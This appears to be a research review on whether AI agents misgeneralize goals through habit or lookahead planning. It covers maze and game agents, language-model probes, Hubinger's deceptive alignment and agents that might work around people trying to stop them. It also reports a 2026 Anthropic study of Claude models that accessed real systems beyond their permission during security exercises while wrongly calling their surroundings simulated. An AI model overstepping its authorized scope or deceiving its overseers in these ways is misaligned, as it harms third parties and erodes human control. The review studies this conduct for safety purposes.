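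In one version, the model had to write the whole plan in advance. In the other, it took one action at a time and could inspect the current situation at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o did best in both versions. It solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the plan in advance using step-by-step reasoning, and 40% when it took one action at a time.

The agents could have avoided this drop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that an agent acting step by step can always do at least as well as the same model planning in advance, provided it has enough steps, because it can gather the task description, write the full plan and then carry it out. For a task that takes ten actions, the agent had 30 calls to the environment, and this strategy uses only 15: 4 to gather the description, 10 to carry out the plan and 1 to report that the task is finished.

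The agents inspected the situation before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions ended 84% of their failed attempts. When a task had no solution, they recognized this in only 8.9% of attempts and otherwise generally tried to solve it anyway. A controller that used an accurate model of the task to predict the results of its actions would rarely make either mistake. But these mistakes don't show that the agents never looked ahead, because predicting the results of actions badly could also cause them.

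Adding an explicit search did not help. In the Tree of Thoughts method, the model proposes several continuations of a partial plan, scores them and keeps the best two. This used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, and it lowered success for three of the four models. Oota and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but their Search program carried out each plan in the environment and then compared the results. Tree of Thoughts relies on the model's own judgment of untried plans, so it can't correct the model's wrong predictions of what an action will do.

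These tests used four older models that don't reason at length before answering: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers chose them because they were testing methods designed for such models, and they acknowledge that reasoning models may behave differently.

### What closed traces leave unknown

None of these studies shows how the strongest current systems choose their actions. The 13 models that Chen and colleagues had to leave out of their analysis include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. A summary of a trace leaves out intermediate steps, so a search tree built from it could be missing important branches. Outside researchers also can't delete a paragraph from a trace they haven't seen and check whether the model's answer changes. The best closed models may or may not search more deeply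 than the open ones and make more use of what they find.

Models' success on long tasks doesn't show whether they act on lookahead either. Oota and colleagues note that an agent can complete a task by following a deliberate plan, taking a roundabout route, remembering a solution or getting lucky. A programming agent might fix a bug because it predicted what each change would do. Or it might make a familiar kind of change, run the tests and respond to the error message in a familiar way. If the tests are informative enough, a long series of such reactions can finish a job that would take a person days, even if the agent never looks more than one step ahead.

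Full access to the traces would help, although a trace can omit lookahead inside the network, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme. The companies that develop these systems have the full traces and could repeat the deletion experiment on their own models, using tasks in which the best first step looks bad until the agent considers what follows.

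## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Researchers have seen goal misgeneralization in video-game and maze agents, and something similar in a language model that moves through a grid. They can usually tell where these agents go, but it is much less clear whether the agents use cached or lookahead control to get there.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The coin agent of Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 game levels with varied obstacles and enemies, so it learned to cope with unfamiliar levels. The team trained three other agents in a similar way:

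| Goal | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Always at the right-hand end | Anywhere in the level | Generally ran past it to the end |
| Cheese | Always in the maze's upper right corner | Anywhere in the maze | Went to the upper right corner |
| Yellow line | Anywhere in the maze | Replaced by a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Chests, which need keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected every key before opening the last chests |

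The coin agent was not completely indifferent to the coin. It missed the coin less often than would an agent that couldn't see the coin and only sometimes bumped into it by chance.

When the coin appeared in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each training level, and their agent went for coins anywhere. The cheese agent's reliance on location was harder to remove and persisted until the cheese had appeared over quite a large part of the maze.

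*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the gem agent misgeneralized only if its designers meant the goal to be a line and not just something yellow. The paper also notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching the gem is therefore weak evidence of competence unless the agent gets there efficiently.

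In the chest experiment, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, but each chest used up a key, so the proxy goal of collecting keys was a means to the real one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training can fail to separate the two goals. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it can never use.

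The chest agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This looks like a cached response to the sight of a key. A lookahead agent that valued keys would do the same only if it wrongly predicted that it could pick those keys up again.

### Running through the wall

Langosco and colleagues found more direct evidence about the coin agent by comparing its policy with the value estimate that helped train it. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin did not noticeably change it.

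The team then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the agent had chosen its moves by predicting where each led and picking the one with the highest estimated value, it should have stopped there. Instead, it kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The policy had learned to move right, even when that meant leaving the spot with the highest estimated value.

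This behavior fits a cached tendency to move right, combined with well-practiced responses to obstacles, but the policy might also plan towards a goal of its own, such as getting as far right as possible. The agent's network has no memory between steps, but some lookahead can fit into a single forward pass, as it does in the chess network. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

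Their statistical definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle the question either. They tested it on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path came from an agent with a goal when the path led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a memorized route. But the method compared agents only with very simple devices, which react to the type of square in front of them. A table that stored the right direction for every square would also follow the efficient path, without predicting anything.

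### What maze agents prefer after two goals

Each of these agents had one goal throughout training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the goal changes partway through. They trained 298 agents to move through small mazes and reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

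They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, chosen from a set of 24 that included a color and two shapes no goal had ever had. They ran each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training gave the agents no reason to rank objects they had never been rewarded for reaching, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, on the Elo scale:

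P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score(A) − score(B))/400))

If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. This works only if the agent's preferences are consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent chose more often in each of the remaining pairs. Excluding near ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct.

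Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the yellow gem result. The two studies used different networks and drew their objects differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict which feature will become the proxy. Even within Brown and Young's study, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the weakest influence of all, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

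Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. An earlier goal could also prevent a new preference from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross never came to value crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger instead.

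### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent's goals by a few numbers, one for each color and shape, and predicts how training changes them. An object's value *v* is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. The probability that the agent goes to the object when it is the only one in the maze is:

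p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on an object raises the values of its features. If we ignore the effects of one feature on another, each update is:

change in a feature's value = k × p(1 − p) × (1 − τv)

Here *k* is how strongly the network learns about that feature, and τ determines how far training goes. The changes stop when the object's value, *v*, reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted τ at 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43, and at that value the agent reaches the object 81% of the time.

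The color and the shape divide any increase in proportion to their *k*. The fitted values were about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 3.5 for diamond. If all features start at 0 and each stage of training runs to completion, the model gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
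| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.80. A red cross therefore starts the second stage more than halfway to 1.43, and cross gains only 0.42 instead of 0.95. Diamond stays at 0.63 throughout the second stage. The agent should then slightly prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its most recent goal was a cross.

The model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner theory, which describes how animals learn that one event signals another. In that theory, all signals present share a single prediction error. This explains what psychologists call blocking, in which a rat that has learned that a light means food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

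The full model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Apart from near ties, it correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% if we ignore runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that uses only the most recent goal scores 77.3% and 71.7%, so the earlier goal clearly matters. The order of the goals matters much less overall, since a version that ignores order scores 87.1% and 78.6%. Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

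These coherent preferences don't show that the agents look ahead. A cached controller that moved towards whichever visible object had the higher stored value would have perfectly consistent preferences, and so would a planner that used the same values as its reward function. Brown and Young changed which objects the agents saw, but not what happened when an agent reached one, so both controllers would make the same choices throughout the test. The resemblance to Rescorla-Wagner doesn't favor cached control either, because it concerns how training changes an agent, not how the trained agent computes. The agents also had to find their way through new mazes, and they may have done this by planning inside the network, as the Sokoban agent does.

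### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on a similar problem. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a text grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The prompt gave the model its goal, and the model had not been trained on these grids, so any wrong goal would have to come from its earlier training.

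The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The team then added keys:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way and a key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
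| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The prompt told the model that if a door blocked its path, it had to go to the key first and then to the door. So although fetching a key to open a door looks like planning, the model may have followed these instructions without working out the steps itself.

The attraction to the useless key is real but fairly weak. When there was no door, 75% of the model's wasted moves went towards the key, but about 97% of its moves were the best available. On the grid with two routes, the model took the key's route 67.3% of the time, while a model with no preference would take it about half the time. The slightly lower success rate with the key could easily be due to chance, since the team ran only about 100 trials of each version.

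Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys are so common in games, and that the instructions don't always override this association. That would make the key a cue for a cached response. The model might instead have misread the grid or the instructions and concluded that it needed the key. The prompt described keys and doors at length even when the grid had no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door.

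### Mistaken belief or wrong goal

If the model fetched the key because it thought a door was in the way, it had a mistaken belief but the right goal. In a lookahead controller, the error would be in its estimate of the current state *s* or its transition model P, not in its reward function R. Telling it that there is no door should then make it ignore the key. If it valued the key for its own sake, the same information would make no difference.

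*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that knowing how an agent thinks the world works helps us predict what it will do in new situations, because its beliefs affect which actions seem best to it. We also need to know the agent's goal to make these predictions.

An agent with the right goal and accurate information can also fail because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this with a score:

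goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

If a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, it must measure the blocks first. In one example, random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures well enough that it could average 18 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, halfway between the two, its score is 0.5. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. A low score isn't enough to tell whether a model is pursuing another goal or not trying hard. Everitt and colleagues also considered counting measurements as a sign of persistence, but warn that a model may keep measuring because it is stuck in a loop. The count therefore can't be used to tell habitual behavior from deliberate behavior.

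### Reading the map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs directly by training a probe to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Using activations from just before the model began its reasoning trace, it classified roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position but was much less accurate about walls.

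The team then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were among the best moves on the map. The share ranged from 88.4% on fairly open grids to 37.4% on the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

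This is a reasonable explanation for some of the failures, but the 57.9% is probably not a reliable estimate of how many. If the map captured the model's beliefs, the model's moves should fit the map better than they fit the real grid. But 82.5% of the moves were among the best on the map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. So the model often had better information than the probe could recover. It could also reread the grid in the prompt while it was reasoning, after the team had taken the activations for the map. On open grids, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a mistaken move could match the map by luck.

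The experiment also can't explain the attraction to the useless key. The probe had no category for keys or doors, so it couldn't show whether the model represented a door as present.

### Plans before and after reasoning

The same activations contained some information about future moves. The team trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so the probe couldn't build a plan by extending its own earlier guesses. Before the reasoning trace, the probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. After the trace, its accuracy rose to 66.5%.

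By contrast, the probe predicted the next five moves better from the activations before the trace than from those after it, although it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because paths through a grid often repeat the same move. The share of correct squares in the reconstructed map also fell, from 75% before the trace to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid and longer plans towards the next move.

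Unlike the studies of the Sokoban agent, this one didn't show that the model acts on the plans the probe reads. The team moved the agent or the goal to another square and copied activations from the changed grid into a run on the original one. Copying a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying every layer always changed it, but that replaces too much of the computation to identify a plan. The model may look ahead when it chooses a move, either in its activations or in its trace, but these experiments don't show that it does.

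### Training that selects a response pattern

A language model can also behave well on its training tasks and badly elsewhere without any plan to do so. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built such a model on purpose. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled "A" correctly and refuses those labeled "B". Bob does the reverse. The questions themselves are the same. After this training, the model behaved roughly like a weighted mixture of the two:

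π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, π₁ and π₂ are Alice's and Bob's ways of responding, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are each about a half.

The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labeled "A". Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labeled "B", it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. When the team trained only on "B" questions instead, the pattern reversed and the model responded mostly as Bob. The reward changed which character the model expressed but left the characters mostly unchanged.

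This is closer to cached control than to lookahead, since a label triggers an answer or a refusal that the model learned earlier. In another version, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 made the model answer questions from those years, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. A deceptive model that behaved well only on tasks from before its training cutoff would show the same pattern, but Barzdukas and colleagues point out that their result requires no planning or intention. They built the characters into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces similar ones.

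## How a wrong goal would show in each kind of agent

When Langosco's group moved the coin, they learned where their agent was heading, but not whether it had planned its route. They could have learned something about its planning, without learning anything about its goal, by changing the same level in other ways. Four imaginary agents in a simple corridor illustrate why.

### Four agents in one corridor

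In a hypothetical example, agents train in a corridor with a coin against the right-hand wall, eight steps from the start. The designers want them to get the coin. A cached coin-seeker follows the corridor and steps towards any coin it sees. A cached wall-seeker follows the corridor until it reaches the right-hand wall. A lookahead agent uses a map of the level to plan a route, to the coin if it is a coin-seeker and to the wall if it is a wall-seeker.

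All four take the same eight steps in training and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favor one over another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward only when the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects agents only by what they do, and an agent that values pressing the button presses it just as often as one that values having the lamp on.

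Suppose an experimenter now tests three changes separately. In the first, she moves the coin into a side room halfway along the corridor. In the second, she leaves the coin at the wall and opens a passage that gets there from the start in three steps. In the third, she leaves the layout alone, teaches the agents somewhere else that coins are now worthless, and watches them in the corridor without giving any reward.

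| Agent | Coin moves to a side room | 3-step shortcut opens | Coin becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached coin-seeker | Goes to the coin | Takes the old 8-step route | Walks to the end |
| Cached wall-seeker | Passes the coin, goes to the wall | Takes the old 8-step route | Walks to the end |
| Lookahead coin-seeker | Goes to the coin | Takes the shortcut | Stays at the start |
| Lookahead wall-seeker | Passes the coin, goes to the wall | Takes the shortcut | Walks to the end |

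Moving the coin shows which goal an agent has, but a cached agent and a lookahead agent with the same goal end up in the same place, so the shortcut is needed to show how each one chooses. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, a lookahead agent values the old route at 0.9⁷ × 10, or 4.78, and the shortcut at 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. These values are the same whether the agent is after the coin or the wall, because both are at the end, so its choice of route doesn't show which one it is after.

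The cached agents have a stored value of 4.78 for the corridor and 0 for the passage. One of them might wander into the passage by chance and find the reward. But with a learning rate of 0.5, it would have to do this six times before the stored value of entering the passage rose above 4.78.

When the coin becomes worthless, only the lookahead coin-seeker changes its behavior. The other three still walk the same eight steps. An experimenter who attributes this to habit may be wrong, because the agent might be a planner whose goal was never the coin. Even the lookahead coin-seeker might keep walking if, like the simulated agents of Garrett and colleagues, it inferred that coins were still valuable in this corridor.

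Real agents would not always fit this pattern. A cached agent that had trained on thousands of layouts might have learned a general response to openings and enter the passage without predicting where it led. A lookahead agent would ignore the passage if its model didn't include it. Taking the shortcut is therefore convincing evidence of lookahead only if the agent has never trained on anything similar.

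### Wrong responses to familiar cues

A cached wrong goal should depend on cues. The cached wall-seeker goes right because the corridor looks the way it did in training, so repainting the corridor might stop it even though the wall is still there. In the experiment with the characters Alice and Bob, changing a label from "A" to "B" turned correct answers into refusals.

The wrong behavior should also vary between contexts. An agent could respond one way in grey corridors and another way in blue ones, with nothing to keep the two responses consistent. An observer might then conclude that it has several unrelated goals, or that it has a wrong goal in one place and the right one in another. Good behavior in one context would therefore be weak evidence of good behavior in the next.

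A cached wrong goal should change slowly, because the agent has to relearn its responses through experience. Experience in blue corridors might not change its response to grey ones. Some of its actions should also look pointless even for reaching the wrong goal, as when the agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory.

### New routes to the wrong goal

A lookahead agent should find ways of reaching its wrong goal that it never practiced. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose actual goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is the easiest way to do this in training, so the robot seems to work well. Later, it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Another robot values sweeping dusty floors, so it scatters the dust again to have more to sweep. A cached robot would be unlikely to do either, although it might vacuum up soil that looked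 like a dirty floor.

The lookahead wall-seeker should also acquire whatever helps it reach its goal, and stop pursuing those things once they no longer help. If a locked door blocked the corridor, it would fetch a key, even if it had never been rewarded for picking one up. If the door opened by itself before it reached the key, it would leave the key where it was. A cached agent that had been rewarded in training for picking up keys would pick this one up whether or not the door was still locked. GPT-OSS-20B's behavior with keys mostly fits the lookahead pattern, although its prompt had told it what to do about doors.

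The two kinds of agent should also respond differently when their usual route is blocked. A cached agent might keep pushing against the obstacle or fall back on another familiar response, while a lookahead agent would go around it. If the obstacle were a person trying to stop the agent, going around them would be much more worrying.

A lookahead agent can also start to misbehave because it has learned something, even if its environment hasn't changed. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well while it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. Once it learns the truth, it has no reason to go on cleaning, whereas a cached robot with the same knowledge would continue. Tests that a lookahead agent passed early on may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave after it has learned more.

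### Agents that do some of each

Many agents would show a mixture of these signs. Suppose the lookahead coin-seeker can search only three steps ahead and relies on stored values beyond that. After the coin becomes worthless, the stored value of the square three steps along is still 0.9⁴ × 10, or 6.56, so the agent heads down the corridor. It discovers that the coin is worth nothing only when it gets within three steps of the end, where its search can reach the coin. The agent acts from habit far from the coin and looks ahead near it, like the rats that kept pressing a lever but lost interest in the chain that came after it.

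A planner's goal can be a kind of cached judgment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can save an agent work by settling in advance which things are worth pursuing. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip this calculation and focus on avoiding pain. But the child would still dislike pain in circumstances where pain no longer has anything to do with reproduction. An agent like this could change how it pursued its goal without changing the goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing computation during training might make planners less common, but also make the remaining ones more likely to pursue proxies.

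Habits can also determine which options a planner considers, such as which moves a model considers in four-in-a-row. Suppose a lookahead coin-seeker only generates plans for going right. When the coin moves to the side room, it never considers going there, so it walks past the coin as a wall-seeker would. Its goal is already correct, so changing the goal would not help. If researchers changed a different planner's goal, its habits might still lead it to consider plans that suited the old goal.

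### Which kind is more dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about lookahead. They introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", which Taufeeque's group later applied to the Sokoban network. If a network that searches for plans has the wrong objective, it can pursue that objective competently in situations that training never covered, because search adapts to a new situation immediately, whereas training can correct a bad heuristic only after it has failed. The network might also take extreme actions that its designers never considered. If it understood its training well enough, it could behave as if it had the intended goal until it no longer needed to, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

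They also argue that training is more likely to produce search when an agent has to cope with many different situations. Training can spend its effort on tuning responses or on building an agent that works out its own. Hubinger and colleagues measure this effort in bits, where one bit cuts the set of possible policies in half. If training has P bits to spend and there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, the total effort that goes into each situation is:

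(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here *x* is the number of bits the agent supplies by searching when it chooses, and f(x) is the part of P that training uses to build an agent that can do this. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses 100 of it. With 10 situations, an agent without search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each, and one with 5 bits of search gets 500 / 10 + 5 = 55. With 1,000 situations, the agent without search gets 1 bit for each, and the one with search gets 5.5.

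Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. In practice, a response that works in one situation often works in similar ones too, which reduces the advantage of search. They also assume that search gives an agent a coherent goal, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The chess network is one reason to doubt that search is sufficient, because its general preference for safe moves often overrides what its lookahead supports.

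Lookahead might also change the agent's goal. A language-model agent on a long task has to keep checking the purpose of each step, or it could spend hours on something that no longer matters. Some alignment researchers worry that such an agent will eventually check the purpose of the task its user gave it. Its training doesn't provide a clear answer, because the agent was rewarded both for finishing tasks and for being helpful, honest and harmless. To work out how these fit together, the agent might imagine situations far outside its training, such as being in charge of its own future. If its good behavior came from cached responses, these might not carry over to its conclusions. An agent with a memory could then apply a single strange conclusion to all its later work.

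Much of this is speculation. The agent might just as well conclude that its goal is what its developers intended. Training also discourages agents from abandoning a task halfway, although it encourages them to reinterpret the steps. A conclusion about goals matters only if the agent acts on it. The models that played four-in-a-row hardly used the deeper moves they wrote about, and agents often abandoned their declared plans. Researchers could test the idea by leading an agent through a long discussion of its goals and comparing its actions before and after.

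Other researchers doubt that an agent needs a model to pursue a goal. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* gives the example of a program that gets through mazes by always following the wall on its right. It has no map and predicts nothing, but it can solve any maze without loops, including mazes it has never seen. The commenter considers it at least somewhat goal-directed. The post's author replies that an agent that learned this rule would probably have inferred it from a model of what mazes are. But the agent could then follow the rule without consulting that model. It would fail where the rule stopped working, for example in a maze where it could follow the same wall in a circle forever.

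An agent that acts from habit, without search, can also do harm competently. For example, a lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads might learn to fire its thrusters according to where it sees red. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander would steer skillfully into the crater, because it has practiced responding to the wrong cue.

More capable agents could combine such responses with powerful tools. An agent might react to a certain kind of message by running a program that finds the fastest route or the cheapest supplier. The mistake would then be in the rule that starts the program, not in the program's search. One could describe this agent as a planner whose goal changes with the situation, and if the rules were simple, researchers might understand it easily. But if they looked inside it for a single overall goal, they might find none and wrongly conclude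 that the agent was safe.

The argument for worrying most about lookahead seems strongest for the worst cases, in which an agent works around people's attempts to stop it. A habitual agent is less likely to find a new way to do this. But habits are also dangerous, because an agent acting from habit may carry on after it learns that it is causing harm, while a planner that cares about the harm can stop right away.

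### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

We can apply the two descriptions to a real case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model.

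In a properly isolated exercise, completing the task never harms an outsider, just as reaching the wall always meant reaching the coin. Once the models were on the real internet, completing the task could harm outsiders. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it did. If the models had a wrong goal, it was probably to finish the task with too little regard for anyone else. This may not strictly be goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training reward, because Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments rewarded some unintended behavior.

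Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one decision point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recent it was:

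| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. It looks like cached control, because the model continued a course of action it had begun unless a new cue interrupted it, even when its stated view of the situation had changed. Calling the situation a simulation may also have been a cached response. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which could bias its models towards this conclusion when they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

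But a planner could also ignore signs that the internet was real. Suppose it values completing the task at 10 and harming a real system at −20, and assigns probability *p* to the system being real. Continuing is worth 10 − 20*p*, so it continues as long as *p* is below 0.5. Evidence that raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 would change how it described its situation but not what it did. A planner that placed no value on avoiding harm would ignore the evidence completely, much as the lookahead wall-seeker ignores the information that the coin is worthless.

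Mythos 5's response to clearer evidence fits this account fairly well. When an inserted message stated outright that it was dealing with the public internet, it never continued by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. One would expect a lookahead agent that is trying to finish its task to change its method and keep its goal in this way.

The fading effect of the reminder is harder to explain this way, because a limit on the task is just as valid three turns later. But the researchers inserted the reminder into an existing record, so the turns after it showed the model carrying on regardless. The model may have taken this as a sign that the reminder didn't apply.

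Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real barely reduced how often the model engaged with the target, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of that engagement was reading information without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model's choice depended on whether it thought it had permission and was not a fixed response to the target, although a prohibition could also work as a cue for a refusal learned in training.

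The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognized a real company's name. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the next ten steps, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time they wrote that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that it was simulated. The written reasoning about the situation therefore strongly affected what the model did next.

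The research model also stopped when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. Its original target had gone offline partway through the exercise, and in one set of replays with these instructions, it ended the task every time within four turns of discovering the problem. When the replays started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. A lookahead agent should respond to a new option like this, and much of the harmful behavior may have come from the model treating the task as something it had to finish. But the instructions also covered this situation directly, so the model could have followed them without comparing outcomes.

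Neither description fits all of this behavior. The models looked for new ways to complete their tasks over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, which is hard to explain by habit alone, but their restraint often depended on a recent or very explicit cue. Plausibly, they pursued the task flexibly, while their caution about other people's systems was closer to a cached response. These experiments mostly changed the text the models read, so they can't establish which computation produced each choice.

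Anthropic also found that more training in environments that reward appropriate behavior at boundaries seems to help. These environments include impossible tasks where the only rewarded response is to accept failure. After a partly trained version of Mythos 5 received this extra training, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same version but had less of this training, scored about 4.1. The scores don't show whether the training strengthened a habit of stopping or changed how the model weighs harm against success.

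The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In these incidents, however, models mistook the real world for a test. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they said their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the experiment can't show how they would behave if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

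## Tests that could find a wrong goal in each kind of agent

Watching an agent misbehave rarely shows whether it acted from habit or looked ahead, as the cybersecurity incidents illustrate. To find out, a developer has to change something and see what the agent does next. The change can be to the value of an outcome, the agent's surroundings, the route to the outcome, or the agent's own plans and reasoning. Most of these changes reveal more about one kind of agent than about the other.

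### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber designed their devaluation experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior in people: weak goal-directed control and unusually strong habits. It would also help a developer who wants to know why an agent keeps doing something it shouldn't. It has five steps:

1. Reward an agent for responding to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time.
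2. Make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that they can't learn from the test.
4. Check whether each copy knows which outcome each response earns.
5. Silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response, then test again.

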